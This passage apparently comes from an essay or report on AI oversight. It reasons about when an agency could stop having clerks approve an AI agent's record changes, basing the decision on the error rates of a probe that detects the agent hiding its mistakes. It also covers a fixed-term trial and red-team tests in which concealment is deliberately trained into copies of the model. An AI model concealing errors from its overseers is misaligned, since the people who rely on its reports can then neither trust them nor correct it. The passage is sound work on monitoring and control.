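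If the agency accepts the stated error rates, the chance of concealment falls to 1.2 percent and the agency no longer needs the clerks. But that conclusion depends on how well the probe works on this model. If the false positive rate stays at 10 percent, the break-even sensitivity is about 66 percent. The agency can therefore ask the developer whether the probe catches at least two-thirds of affected models of this kind.

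A fixed-term trial would give the developer time to find out. For six months, the agency could let the agent change addresses and telephone numbers without approval, while clerks continued to approve anything that affects a payment. If a concealed mistake in an address is only ten times as bad as an unnecessary check, the agency can accept a chance of concealment of up to about 9 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the trial would be reasonable even without the probe. Because the low stakes justify the trial, the agency does not have to claim that the clean result has proved anything yet.

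Meanwhile, an outside team would train concealment into copies of the same model and mix them with clean copies. If the probe caught all eight affected copies, the agency could be 95 percent confident that the probe's sensitivity was above the break-even point. If the probe missed one, the agency would need a total of twelve affected copies to reach the same confidence. Copies of one model are not fully independent, so a careful agency would ask for more copies and have the team vary how it trained them. If the developer did not deliver the results within six months, the clerks would go back to approving every change.
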